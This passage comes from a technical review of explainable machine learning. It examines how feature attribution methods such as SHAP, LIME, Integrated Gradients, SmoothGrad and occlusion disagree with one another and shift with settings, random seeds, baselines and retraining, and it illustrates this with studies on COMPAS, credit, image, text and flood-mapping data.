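To keep sampling error out of the comparison, the researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, which took 2,000 samples for the tabular data. Müller and colleagues measured this kind of error by repeatedly running KernelSHAP on networks trained on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. With 25 samples, the default in the software library Captum, the explanations from two runs on the same network were on average about 80,000 apart in Euclidean distance. With 125 samples, the distance was 0.21. The distance at 25 samples is probably so large because KernelSHAP fits a linear model, and 25 samples cannot determine 30 coefficients. Comparing KernelSHAP with another method at that default setting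 therefore mostly measures noise.

On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient-based methods fell into two groups. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient times Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, on every measure and for every model they applied these methods to. Agreement between methods from different groups was consistently poor. The groups differ because only Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients multiply slopes by the inputs. This split appears even for logistic regression.

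The most quoted result for COMPAS concerns negative rank correlations, which mean that two methods tend to rank the features in opposite order. In the preprint, 10 of the 15 method pairs had negative correlations for several defendants when they explained the neural network. The journal version, which used a smaller network trained on a different split of the data, reports 14 pairs, so such counts apply only to one trained network. The counts also make the disagreement seem worse than it is, because single correlations vary widely with so few features. Two unrelated rankings of seven features have an average correlation of zero with a standard deviation of 0.41. Among about 1,200 test cases, even methods that usually agree fairly well will produce some negative values.

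Chance levels explain another pattern in the COMPAS results. Krishna and colleagues note that feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement tended to be somewhat higher than the other measures, and with $k = 5$ and seven features, these two measures have the highest chance levels. Chance does not explain why rank agreement fell as they raised $k$, because its chance level is 1/7 for every $k$. The methods therefore match better at the top of the list than further down.

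Agreement was lower on news text, where each word is a feature. With $k = 11$, about a quarter of an average sentence, most method pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. Chance would give about 0.02 for a sentence of 44 words, so a pair at 0.08 agrees more than random lists would, but a reader comparing the two explanations would hardly notice. Methods agreed more on which words belonged in the top 11 than on their exact ranks. The gradient and Gradient times Input had a feature agreement of 0.61, against a chance level of 0.25. Both measures were well below 1, but the disagreement looks larger when measured by rank agreement.

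### The number and size of the features

Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features, since it was stronger for German Credit than for COMPAS and stronger still for text. Part of this increase comes from the measures. Chance alone gives a rank agreement of 0.14 with seven features, 0.05 with 20 and 0.02 with 44, so the score would fall even if the methods agreed only at chance level in every dataset.

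The journal version contains a fairer test. The researchers measured disagreement between methods for neural networks on four tabular datasets, the largest with 128 features. They used rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, whose chance levels do not depend on the number of features. Disagreement did not change drastically between 7 and 128 features, except that LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the largest dataset. The number of features therefore seems to matter less in itself than the first comparison suggested, although four datasets that also differ in subject and difficulty are too few to be sure.

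They also suggest that more complex models cause more disagreement, because the neural network's agreement scores were similar to or lower than those for logistic regression. The evidence for random forests and boosted trees is limited because these models have no usable gradients, so only LIME and KernelSHAP can be compared.

The results for images are the most extreme in both directions:

| Methods | What counts as a feature | Measure | Score |
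|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and KernelSHAP | Image region | Rank correlation | 0.90 |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | Image region | Feature agreement | 0.95 |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | Image region | Signed rank agreement | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | Pixel | Rank correlation | 0.001 |

Krishna and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that disagreement depends on granularity, the size of the units that receive a score. For example, suppose an image has four pixels, the first two on a dog and the last two on grass. One method scores them 5, 1, 3 and 0, and the other scores them 1, 5, 0 and 3. The rank correlation over pixels is −0.6. If we add up the scores within each region, both methods give the dog 6 and the grass 3, so they agree perfectly. Two heat maps can therefore highlight the same object even when their pixel correlation is near zero.

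The experiment cannot show that granularity made the difference, because no pair of methods appears at both levels. LIME and KernelSHAP work in nearly the same way, so we would expect them to agree. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad already disagreed on the seven features of COMPAS, where there was no choice between pixels and regions. The regions also came from outlines of whole objects. Many photographs contain only a few objects, and it is easier to agree on the order of three regions than of 50,000 pixels.

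When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking whether both explain the same model output at the same granularity, and only then comparing value functions. This check takes almost no effort, and in the image experiment it would rule out any comparison between the regional scores and the pixel scores.

### Do the same methods always disagree?

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared methods using Kendall's coefficient, which rescales pairwise rank agreement to run from −1 to 1. According to Müller and colleagues, that paper and others like it found frequent disagreement but no consistent order among the method pairs, especially on complex data. A consistent order could have helped users learn which methods to avoid combining. However, those studies covered only one or a few models, so the lack of a pattern could have been due to chance.

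Müller and colleagues repeated the comparison on their sets of retrained networks. After dropping the less accurate networks, they had 51 to 100 for each of three tables and 20 for AG News. They applied five methods to every network (the six above without Gradient times Input) and ranked the ten method pairs from closest to furthest apart. Then they checked whether different networks gave the same ranking.

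When pairs of methods were ranked by how much their top features overlapped, the rankings from two networks had an average Kendall correlation of 0.63 to 0.67, depending on the dataset. Typical networks must be less consistent than this suggests, because the average includes only correlations with a p-value below 0.05. With ten pairs to rank, this filter removes everything between about −0.5 and 0.5. Agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad on one network is therefore weak evidence that they will agree on another, even if it is equally accurate. Contrary to the earlier reports, the rankings were no less stable for news text than for the small tables.

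The choice of measure mattered even more than the choice of network. The gradient and Integrated Gradients were the second closest pair on all three tables when measured by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between scores. On two of those tables, however, the same pair had the least overlap in top features for the median network.

Euclidean distance depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. The scores (0.01, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.01) rank two features in opposite order but are only 0.014 apart, while (1, 2) and (2, 4) rank them identically but are 2.2 apart. In these networks, gradient-based scores were small and LIME and KernelSHAP scores were often larger, so Euclidean distance partly sorts the methods by scale. This result supports the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, almost all of whom had rejected raw scores as a basis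 for comparison. The Euclidean rankings were highly consistent, up to 0.95 on some tables, but this does not show that the methods agree on the top-ranked features.

No pair of methods disagreed strongly on every dataset and every measure. Müller and colleagues conclude that practitioners who want diverse explanations have to find them by trial and error.

### Clear cases and ambiguous ones

Agreement also depends on the input. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, studied a language model that sorts medical abstracts into five disease groups without training on that task. They compared SHAP, LIME, occlusion, Gradient times Input and a method that combines gradients with attention weights, which the model uses to relate words to each other. For each abstract, they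 computed the Jaccard index of the methods' 20 highest-scoring tokens (words or parts of words).

The methods agreed strongly in well-defined categories, but both their agreement and the model's accuracy dropped markedly in ambiguous ones. The methods probably agree on clear summaries because these contain a few words that decide the category, and almost any method will identify them. In a vague summary, many words have similarly small scores, so slight differences between methods can change their order.

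If that is right, researchers who test agreement on confident, typical predictions will overestimate it, and methods will agree least on the cases people most want explained. High agreement on the clear cases also does not prove that the explanations are faithful, since methods with similar formulas can miss the same things.

### How practitioners deal with disagreement

Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues recruited them through the explainable machine learning groups of three American companies, so the 84% describes specialists who routinely compare methods, rather than people who run only SHAP and therefore never see a conflict.

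In a separate online study, another 25 people, 13 from academia and 12 from industry, each looked at five pairs of explanations for predictions on COMPAS. They judged 68% of the pairs to be mostly or completely in disagreement. How to interpret this figure depends on how the researchers picked the examples, which the paper describes inconsistently. According to the main text, the examples had various levels of agreement, but according to an appendix, the researchers chose the defendant with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods. If the appendix is right, participants judged most pairs to conflict even though they saw the examples where the methods agreed most by that measure.

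Participants who saw a disagreement then chose which explanation to rely on. When each method was an option, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and Gradient times Input 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent its paper was, and another third were based on intuition about which features should matter. Another 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Participants from industry cited theory more often than academics, who more often trusted their intuition.

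Choosing by intuition is especially risky in research, because a scientist who keeps whichever explanation looks plausible will mostly confirm what the field already believes. In 38% of disagreements, however, participants did not choose and said that it depends. One said the choice depended on whether the aim was to compare a case with a baseline or to understand the model's immediate local behaviour. That answer is sound, since the two aims require different formulas.

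Later authors most often quote this study's finding that 86% of participants had no principled way to resolve disagreements. That percentage is based on the 14 people who reported disagreements in their own work and described how they handled them. Seven used personal rules of thumb and five did not know what to do, and these 12 people make up the 86%. The other two used a measure of faithfulness. Some of the rules of thumb were arbitrary, such as preferring the method with better documentation, but others referred to a method's theoretical basis, which is not an unreasonable criterion. The sample is too small to give a reliable percentage for the profession, but it does show that experienced users were at a loss, and one wrote that "I hope research community can provide some guidance".

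*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) displays explanations from LIME and two versions of SHAP side by side, together with rules taken from the model, so that experts can compare them with what they know about the subject. It computes no agreement score, so users judge the disagreement by eye. Three specialists tried it and found it useful for avoiding too much trust in a prediction, though the one without a background in explanation methods had trouble relating the rules to the attribution scores.

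## How much do the settings of a single method change its answer?

Comparisons between attribution methods usually use one choice of settings for each method. Changing the settings of a single method can also produce conflicting results, including scores of opposite sign for the same part of an image.

### The baseline of Integrated Gradients

The factor $x_i - x'_i$ in Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline, however much the model depends on that feature. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. With the common all-zeros baseline, a blood sugar level of zero would receive no attribution for the patient's high predicted risk, even though that level would be fatal. For the same reason, a black baseline gives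 black pixels no attribution, so the method did not highlight the black parts of a killer whale in the paper's photograph.

For the function $x_1 x_2^2$ at (3, 1), the scores are 1 and 2 with baseline (0, 0) but 0 and 3 with baseline (3, 0), although the function outputs zero at both baselines. This is partly intended, since a feature at its baseline value counts as absent and should get no credit. The problem arises when the baseline value itself carries information, as a blood sugar level of zero does.

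Sturmfels and colleagues tried four other baselines for images, and each has a drawback. The valid image furthest from the input differs from it at every pixel, but it still contains a lot of information about the input, so it represents absence poorly. A blurred copy gives low scores to pixels that resemble their neighbours. Random noise, either uniform or centred on the input, will match the input at some pixels by chance. Averaging over many random baselines removes these accidental matches. The average can also run over training images, which play the same role as SHAP's background data, but this needs more samples to converge.

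Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines by removing the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 correctly classified images and recording how fast the network's output for the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, so part of the result depends on how closely the test resembles the baseline. They do not name a best baseline.

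### Noise and sample size in SmoothGrad

*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) was the first systematic study of how settings affect attribution maps. It covered seven methods: the gradient, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, occlusion, LIME and Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for the smallest area to blur so that the network no longer recognises the object. The study used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and two image networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Each network came in a regular version and one trained adversarially, on images with small, deliberately misleading pixel changes. All four networks classified every photograph correctly.

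The table gives the average structural similarity index between the map for a reference setting and the maps for other settings. The index is 1 for identical images.

| What changed | GoogLeNet | GoogLeNet, adversarial | ResNet | ResNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad: 50 noisy copies against 100 to 800 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Meaningful Perturbation: random seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
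| LIME: random seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Occlusion: patch width changed by one pixel | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Occlusion: patch width from 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Increasing the number of noisy copies from 50 to 800 cuts SmoothGrad's estimation error to about a quarter, so most of the difference between the two resulting maps is error in the 50-copy map. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes adjusting a setting step by step until the explanations stop changing. This procedure is suitable for choosing a sample size.

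The procedure works less well for the noise level, because each level defines a different average. When Bansal and colleagues changed the noise's standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.3, the maps for the regular networks varied widely. More noise made the maps of the regular ResNet messier and those of the adversarially trained one smoother. Sturmfels and colleagues show that the version of SmoothGrad that multiplies by the input closely resembles Integrated Gradients averaged over baselines drawn from noise around the image, so choosing a noise level is much like choosing a baseline.

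The adversarially trained networks gave steadier SmoothGrad maps because their gradients hardly change when pixels change slightly, so all the noisy copies of an image have similar gradients. The advantage was smaller for LIME and disappeared for large changes of patch size in occlusion. Bansal and colleagues suggest that adversarial training protects a network against small pixel changes but not against the loss of a whole region. Adversarial training also lowered ResNet's accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to 56%.

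Smoothing can also make different models look alike. Bansal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps of the regular ResNet with plain gradient maps of the adversarially trained one. As they added noisy copies, the average similarity rose by a factor of up to 1.4. With Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, it rose from 0.24 to 0.38. They warn that users could conclude that the two networks work the same way. But smoothing may reveal something the networks really share, because noise in one map lowers its similarity to any other map. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that similar smoothed maps are weak evidence of similar models.

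### Neighbourhood width and image segments in LIME

In LIME, a setting called the kernel width determines how fast a variant's weight falls with its distance from the input. Suppose a model computes $f(x) = x^3 - 3x$ and we want to explain its output at 0. If the points in the neighbourhood follow a normal distribution around 0 with standard deviation $s$, the best-fitting line has the slope

$$3s^2 - 3$$

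For $s = 0.5$ the slope is −2.25, and for $s = 2$ it is 9. Both are correct, because the function falls close to 0 and rises over a wider range. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows mathematically that LIME's coefficients can change sign in this way and all vanish when the width is very small. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel and colleagues (2022) observed both kinds of sensitivity to width in practice. Their explanation of one prediction by a random forest trained on wine data changed drastically with the width. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero, probably because hardly any variant was close enough to count.

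The width of the neighbourhood matters more for some inputs than for others. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) uses an artificial model with a band of one class between two regions of another. Narrow and wide neighbourhoods gave similar scores for inputs well inside a region, but significantly different scores for inputs near a boundary. A loan applicant just below the approval threshold is near such a boundary, and is also the most likely to ask for an explanation.

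Advice on choosing a width conflicts. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends a large width to avoid the range where coefficients vanish, but a large width gives every variant nearly the same weight, so the explanation is no longer local. *OptiLIME* (2020) finds that a wider neighbourhood makes explanations more repeatable but worsens their fit to the model. In a simulation in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), narrower widths recovered the known structure more clearly. That paper also notes that no criterion for choosing a width is widely accepted for real data, where the structure is unknown.

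*Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that even a slight change in width can greatly alter LIME's coefficients on the German Credit data. But it measures each change relative to the size of the coefficient, which makes changes in coefficients near zero look large. Some of these changes may not affect the top-ranked features.

For images, LIME also needs a segmentation, which determines what counts as a feature by dividing the picture into regions that each receive one score. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect a fungal infection and missing husk in photographs of barley grains. Two segmentations of the same grain gave different LIME maps for the same network. For their main experiments, they tried many segmentations and kept one that consistently divided the grain into several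 small pieces.

They found a similar problem with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network using a rule for each layer. When they ranked 14 explanations for the husk network on a combination of quality measures, one set of rules for this method came first and another came 13th. A paper that reports the method's name without its rules therefore leaves out essential information.

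### Patch size in occlusion

Occlusion works best when the patch is about as large as the object, but the user usually doesn't know the object's size in advance. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on an empty background and varied the width of the patch from 5 to 53 pixels. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels gave blank maps, because enough of the ball remained visible for the network to recognise it. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. For this smaller ball, a 53-pixel patch can produce a highlighted area 71 pixels wide if any overlap lowers the output.

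### What to put in the hole: the flood experiment

Occlusion also requires choosing what to fill the patch with. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied the shape and contents of the patch for a network that finds flooded areas in satellite radar images. They trained the network on part of a dataset of about 450 hand-labelled images from eleven floods. Water usually appears dark in radar images, so a grey or black patch is not neutral, and the network may classify it as water.

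The network labels each pixel as water or background. To score a patch, Schlegel and Hänsch replaced its contents and measured the average drop in water probability across pixels outside the patch that the network had labelled as water. A positive score means the patch's original contents raised the water probability elsewhere, and a negative score means they lowered it.

To test the effect of patch shape, they compared squares 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide, with and without overlap, and irregular segments that follow the structures in the image. Patches of the same area had scores of similar size whatever their shape, but smaller patches had smaller scores because they remove less information. The location of the scores also changed. A large square over a narrow river also covers the banks, so its single score can't show whether the river or the banks mattered. Segments that follow the river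 largely avoid this problem. Small squares also give more detail but take longer, because covering a 512-pixel image without overlap takes 4,096 squares that are 8 pixels wide, compared with 16 that are 128 pixels wide.

For the contents, they used 32-pixel squares and five kinds of replacement:

| Replacement | What it does | Typical map |
|---|---|---|
| Channel minimum | Fills the patch with the darkest value | Mostly positive, higher for background than for water |
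| Class mean | Fills the patch with the average background value | Depends on the scene, with signs that can reverse |
| Random local constant | Fills the patch with one value drawn from its surroundings | Similar to the class mean, with more local variation |
| Patch from another image | Inserts a random piece of a different scene | Similar to the class mean, with more contrast between classes |
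| Pixel shuffling | Rearranges the pixels inside the patch | Highlights the edges of the water |

The random constants and the patches from other images behave like the class mean because most of the dataset is background, so on average both insert something that looks like land.

The results contradict each other most clearly in scenes with wide rivers and roughly equal amounts of water and land. With the class mean, water had positive scores and background had negative ones. Pixel shuffling reversed the signs, and with the channel minimum both were mostly positive. A hydrologist who saw only one of these maps could conclude that the network relies on open water, that open water confuses it, or that it relies mainly on the land.

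These maps can all be correct measurements of the same network, and they differ because the researchers removed different information. Using the class mean removes the darkness of the water. Shuffling the pixels keeps the darkness but destroys their arrangement, which matters little in the middle of a lake and a great deal at a shoreline.

Schlegel and Hänsch also report that the class mean produced opposite patterns in different groups of scenes. For example, water worked against the prediction in scenes that were almost entirely flooded and supported it in scenes with wide rivers. This finding is weaker than it looks because they formed the groups partly from the average scores that water and land received with the class mean, so some difference between the groups was built in. Comparing replacements within a group doesn't have this problem.

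To test faithfulness, they deleted the highest-scoring regions first and tracked the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and the true water. If a map is faithful, the Dice score should fall quickly. They first replaced the deleted regions with random noise, but the network classified the noise as water, so they instead replaced water with the average land value and land with the average water value.

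Maps from the channel minimum did poorly. The Dice score stayed near 0.8 until about 60% of the regions were deleted in the most flooded scenes, and 85 to 95% in some scenes with little water. The class mean did well in scenes with wide rivers, where the score fell to about 0.3 after 30% of the regions were deleted, and in scenes with tiny spots of water, where it fell as low after 10%. In the other scenes, it did nearly as poorly as the minimum. Pixel shuffling did well only where the water was narrow or fragmented.

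No replacement was best everywhere. Maps that ranked water above land always did better, but that may reflect the test more than the maps. The Dice score measures how well the network still finds the water, so deleting water is likely to lower it whatever else the network relied on. Schlegel and Hänsch themselves suspect that pixel shuffling sometimes passed for the wrong reason, because shuffling a patch over a small pond mixes water with land, and the pond then scores highly because its edge is gone.

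### Which step matters most?

In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) split methods such as LIME and SHAP into steps and recombined them. Each method divides the image into segments, selects combinations of segments to hide, runs the network and turns the outputs into scores. They tested over 300 combinations of steps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, which required close to a billion network runs. To measure quality, they deleted pixels in order of importance, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and took the difference between the average outputs, with higher values indicating better explanations.

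With thousands of randomly selected combinations of hidden segments, four scoring rules, including those of LIME and SHAP, had almost the same quality, between 24.0 and 25.8. When combinations were selected the way SHAP's software does by default, hiding very few or nearly all segments first, quality dropped to between 14.7 and 18.8, and SHAP's own rule fell from 24.0 to 18.8. Segments that follow the image did better than a square grid, and blending scores across segment edges helped in every case. Papers that compare LIME with SHAP may therefore mostly be comparing how the packages select combinations and divide the image.

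The scoring rule did matter when there were few samples. With 50 random combinations, the LIME and SHAP rules scored 6.8, while the simpler rules, which only average outputs, scored 16.0. As with KernelSHAP on the breast cancer data, there were too few samples to fit the regression reliably.

Pihlgren and Främling measured how good the maps were, not how similar, and two equally good maps can still highlight different regions. Their results agree with those of Schlegel and Hänsch on the importance of segments. But because they always filled the hidden segments with the same average colour, their results can't show how much the replacement matters in comparison.

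Bansal and colleagues scored their maps on how well the maps located the main object and on tests that delete or insert the top-ranked pixels. For a single image and a regular network, changing a setting made the location error vary, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. The dataset-wide averages that papers usually report did not reflect this sensitivity in individual maps.

A benchmark average can stay steady even when explanations for individual cases are unstable. Changing LIME's random seed makes the map better for some photographs and worse for others, and over 1,735 photographs the changes nearly cancel. Changing the number of segments moves the scores of many maps in the same direction, so it affects the average more. The standard deviation of the average insertion score was 130.5 times as large when the number of segments changed as when the seed changed.

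### When do the sizes change, and when does the ranking?

A setting can change every score and leave the ranking as it was. Suppose features $i$ and $j$ have positive scores, with $\phi_i$ larger than $\phi_j$, and a new setting moves them by $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$. If both scores stay positive, the features swap places only if

$$\delta_j - \delta_i > \phi_i - \phi_j$$

Changing the baseline can easily reorder the features because it shifts their scores by different amounts, whereas multiplying all scores by the same positive factor preserves their ranks. For the linear model $2x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 5), Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 2 and $x_2$ a score of 5 with baseline (0, 0), but scores of 2 and 1 with baseline (0, 4).

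Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured sizes and ranks in the same experiment. Patel trained a random forest on American census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then kept the model fixed. Before each prediction, the software replaced the person's age with the midpoint of an age band. There were 3, 5 or 10 bands, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people. With three equal-width bands, for example, everyone under about 41 counted as 29. Patel explained the predictions for 120 people with KernelSHAP and LIME, and compared the change in age's score with the change from rerunning the method with a new seed.

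For KernelSHAP, the median change was larger than the sampling noise in all six versions, by factors of 2.4 to 59. The factor of 59 is so large partly because the noise was small. In absolute terms, age's score moved by about two percentage points of predicted probability. For LIME, the median change exceeded the noise only with three bands. LIME's scores moved less and were noisier, so with more than three bands, a user comparing two single runs couldn't have told the effect of the bands from chance.

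The rankings barely changed overall. The median rank correlation between the original and the banded explanations was at least 0.979 in every version, and the median overlap of the top three features was 100%. With 12 features, one feature moving two places and two others moving one place each gives a correlation of 0.979. However, under KernelSHAP with three equal-width bands, age moved by at least one place for 80% of people, a change that the correlation over all features barely reflects.

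Banding is a choice about the data rather than a setting of the explanation method, although LIME's software also bands continuous features by default. Patel proves that for KernelSHAP, banding is exactly equivalent to explaining the original model with rounded ages in both the person's record and the background data. The model therefore receives different input, so part of the change in the scores may correctly reflect a change in its behaviour. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but the predicted probability may have changed slightly for others.

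The ranking also stays stable more easily here than it would in most scientific uses. Patel altered one feature out of 12, and the gaps between the top features were evidently larger than the shift. In an image with 50,000 pixels or a dataset with thousands of genes, many scores are close together, and a shift of the same size could reorder hundreds of them.

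## What changes when the explanation is rerun or the model retrained?

An attribution can change when an analyst reruns the explanation or retrains the model, even if the method and its settings stay the same. Researchers often do both in one analysis and see only the combined effect.

### Why LIME and SHAP change from run to run

LIME fits its linear model to a new random set of altered inputs on each run. Few of the models it explains are linear, so a different set gives different coefficients.

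The general-purpose versions of SHAP can randomly sample the background rows and, when there are too many to evaluate, the feature combinations. Eight features make only 256 combinations, so the software can evaluate them all. The 16 features of German Credit make 65,536, and a budget of 1,024 covers less than 2% of them.

In a linear model, a feature's score is its coefficient times its distance from the background average, so the error from the choice of background rows is easy to calculate. With 100 random rows, that average has a standard error of one tenth of the feature's standard deviation. If a rise of one standard deviation adds 0.05 to the predicted risk, the score has a standard error of 0.005. In the earlier example, the scores for savings and loan duration were 0.051 and 0.049. If the errors are independent, two runs will rank these features in different orders about 48% of the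 time. With target scores of 0.06 and 0.04, this happens less than 1% of the time.

Some versions of SHAP have no random step. TreeSHAP, for example, computes exact scores for models made of decision trees. When *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* ran it ten times on the same input, the scores did not change.

### Five explanations of one prediction

To separate the two kinds of variation, Hwang and colleagues used one seed for training the model and another for drawing SHAP's background rows. They varied one seed at a time across five values, so each prediction had five explanations and ten pairs to compare. They did this for four public datasets and five types of model: single decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. Each explanation used 100 background rows, a number common in SHAP's own tutorials.

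They judged the differences against artificial explanations. For rankings, they generated random pairs based on the same order, making a ranking less likely the more pairs of features it had out of order. For score sizes, they divided a total of 0.4 at random among the features. They calculated the average difference between artificial pairs under several versions of the random model, and counted a pair of real explanations as unstable if it differed by more than the lowest of these averages.

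By Euclidean distance, about 0% of the comparisons were unstable in any dataset. The rankings of the same explanations changed often, especially for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data:

| Dataset | People | Features | Pairs of runs with unstable top three | Pairs of runs with a different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
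| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

The random reference makes the top-three test sound stricter than it is. The threshold for German Credit was a Jaccard distance of 0.298, and two top-three lists that differ in one feature are already 0.5 apart. Any change in membership therefore counted as unstable, and the 49% is the share of pairs whose lists did not contain the same three features. Changes in the leading feature can be counted without a reference, and they were almost as common on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting which borrowers will fall seriously behind on payments.

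The 0% for Euclidean distance is not evidence of stability either, because the threshold was very high. Hwang and colleagues' formula sets it at about 0.125 for ten features. The scores (0.01, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.01) from the earlier example rank two features in opposite orders but are only 0.014 apart.

Larger background samples reduce the disagreement. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three features fell from 49% with 100 background rows to 19% with 1,600. The software evaluated all 1,024 combinations of the ten features, so the choice of rows was the only source of randomness. On Diabetes, the disagreement vanished when the background was the whole training set of 313 patients. For the neural networks on German Credit, 9 to 13% of pairs still differed with all 790 training rows as the background, because SHAP was still sampling the feature combinations.

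Explanations can disagree more when there are more features. In a further test on 420 heart patients with 278 features each, the top three features differed in 78 to 84% of pairs and the top feature in 34 to 38%. Many scientific datasets are more like this one than like loan application data. However, the test was small, and the software kept only ten nonzero scores in each explanation.

### Confident predictions

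Explanations can be unstable even when the model is confident. In Alice's rejection, the network put her probability of being a bad risk at 0.94. Yet over five runs, the score for her existing credit lines had a median of 0.004 and a maximum of 0.084, and its rank varied from second to eleventh.

Hwang and colleagues compared the explanations of confident predictions (above 0.9 or below 0.1) with those of uncertain predictions (between 0.4 and 0.6). The uncertain predictions usually had less stable explanations, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the confident ones did for several types of model.

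The likely reason is that only 6.7% of these borrowers fell behind, so most confident predictions are about ordinary borrowers. If the model's average output is 7% and this borrower's is 2%, the ten scores must add up to −0.05. Many of them will be tiny and close together, so a small error can reorder them. Methods agreed best on the clear medical abstracts described earlier, where a few words decided the category, but a confident prediction that nothing unusual will happen may have no such deciding feature.

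### Repeatable scores for a different question

The cluster centres mentioned earlier come from K-means, which groups similar rows. Using them instead of random rows makes the scores more repeatable but changes the quantity being estimated, because a model's output for an average case can differ from the average of its outputs. For example, suppose the model is $f(x) = x^2$ and the background values are −1, 0 and 1. The average output is 2/3, so at $x = 1$ the feature scores 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. If a single centre at 0 replaces the three values, the score is 1 on every run.

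Hwang and colleagues measured this drift by comparing each result with the scores from the full training data. On Give Me Some Credit, K-means scores were about three to eight times as far from the full-data scores as those from random rows or from CTE, a method that picks a representative sample of rows. For the single decision tree, the top three features differed from the full-data top three in 89% of K-means runs, 6% of random runs and 16% of CTE runs. The comparison is most reliable for the tree because some neural networks gave slightly different outputs in the two sets of runs.

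With only ten features, the full-data scores involve no sampling, so they measure exactly how this borrower differs from the borrowers in the training data. The k-means scores compare the borrower with 100 typical borrowers instead. An analyst who tested only repeatability would choose k-means, and would usually publish a different top three than the full-data scores give.

### How equally accurate models can rank features in opposite orders

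More computation can remove the differences between runs of SHAP on the same model, but not the differences between models. Suppose rainfall depends on sea temperature at two neighbouring points, so that $y = x_1 + x_2$, and the two standardised temperatures have a correlation of 0.95. One trained model is $1.2x_1 + 0.8x_2$ and another is $0.8x_1 + 1.2x_2$. Each leaves only about 0.1% of the variation in rainfall unexplained, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal and the errors in the two coefficients almost cancel. Averaged over many days, SHAP ranks $x_1$ first for one model and $x_2$ first for the other, and each ranking is correct for its own model.

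In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) explain why some training procedures exaggerate such differences. A boosting algorithm builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. When two features are correlated, the one that the first tree happens to choose captures the signal they share, so later trees use the other less. The Lasso goes further and tends to drop the other feature, as it did with correlated genes in the leukaemia experiment. The trees of a random forest learn independently, so over many trees both features get a similar share of the credit.

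For boosting, they predict that the leading feature's score is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times its partner's, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two, which gives a ratio of 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9. In their simulations, which counted how often the trees split on each feature, the ratio was only 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. The mechanism is plausible, but the formula greatly overstates the size of the effect for ordinary trees.

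### The impossibility theorem

The main result of Caraker and colleagues is a theorem about global rankings, such as those by average absolute SHAP value. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the score of feature $j$ in model $f$, and let $j \succ k$ mean that the ranking puts $j$ above $k$. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to $f$ if $j \succ k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model.
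- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, there are models $f$ and $f'$ with

$$\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f) \quad \text{and} \quad \varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f')$$

Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, say $j$. If the ranking is stable, $j$ also comes first for $f'$. But a ranking faithful to $f'$ has to put $k$ first, which is a contradiction.

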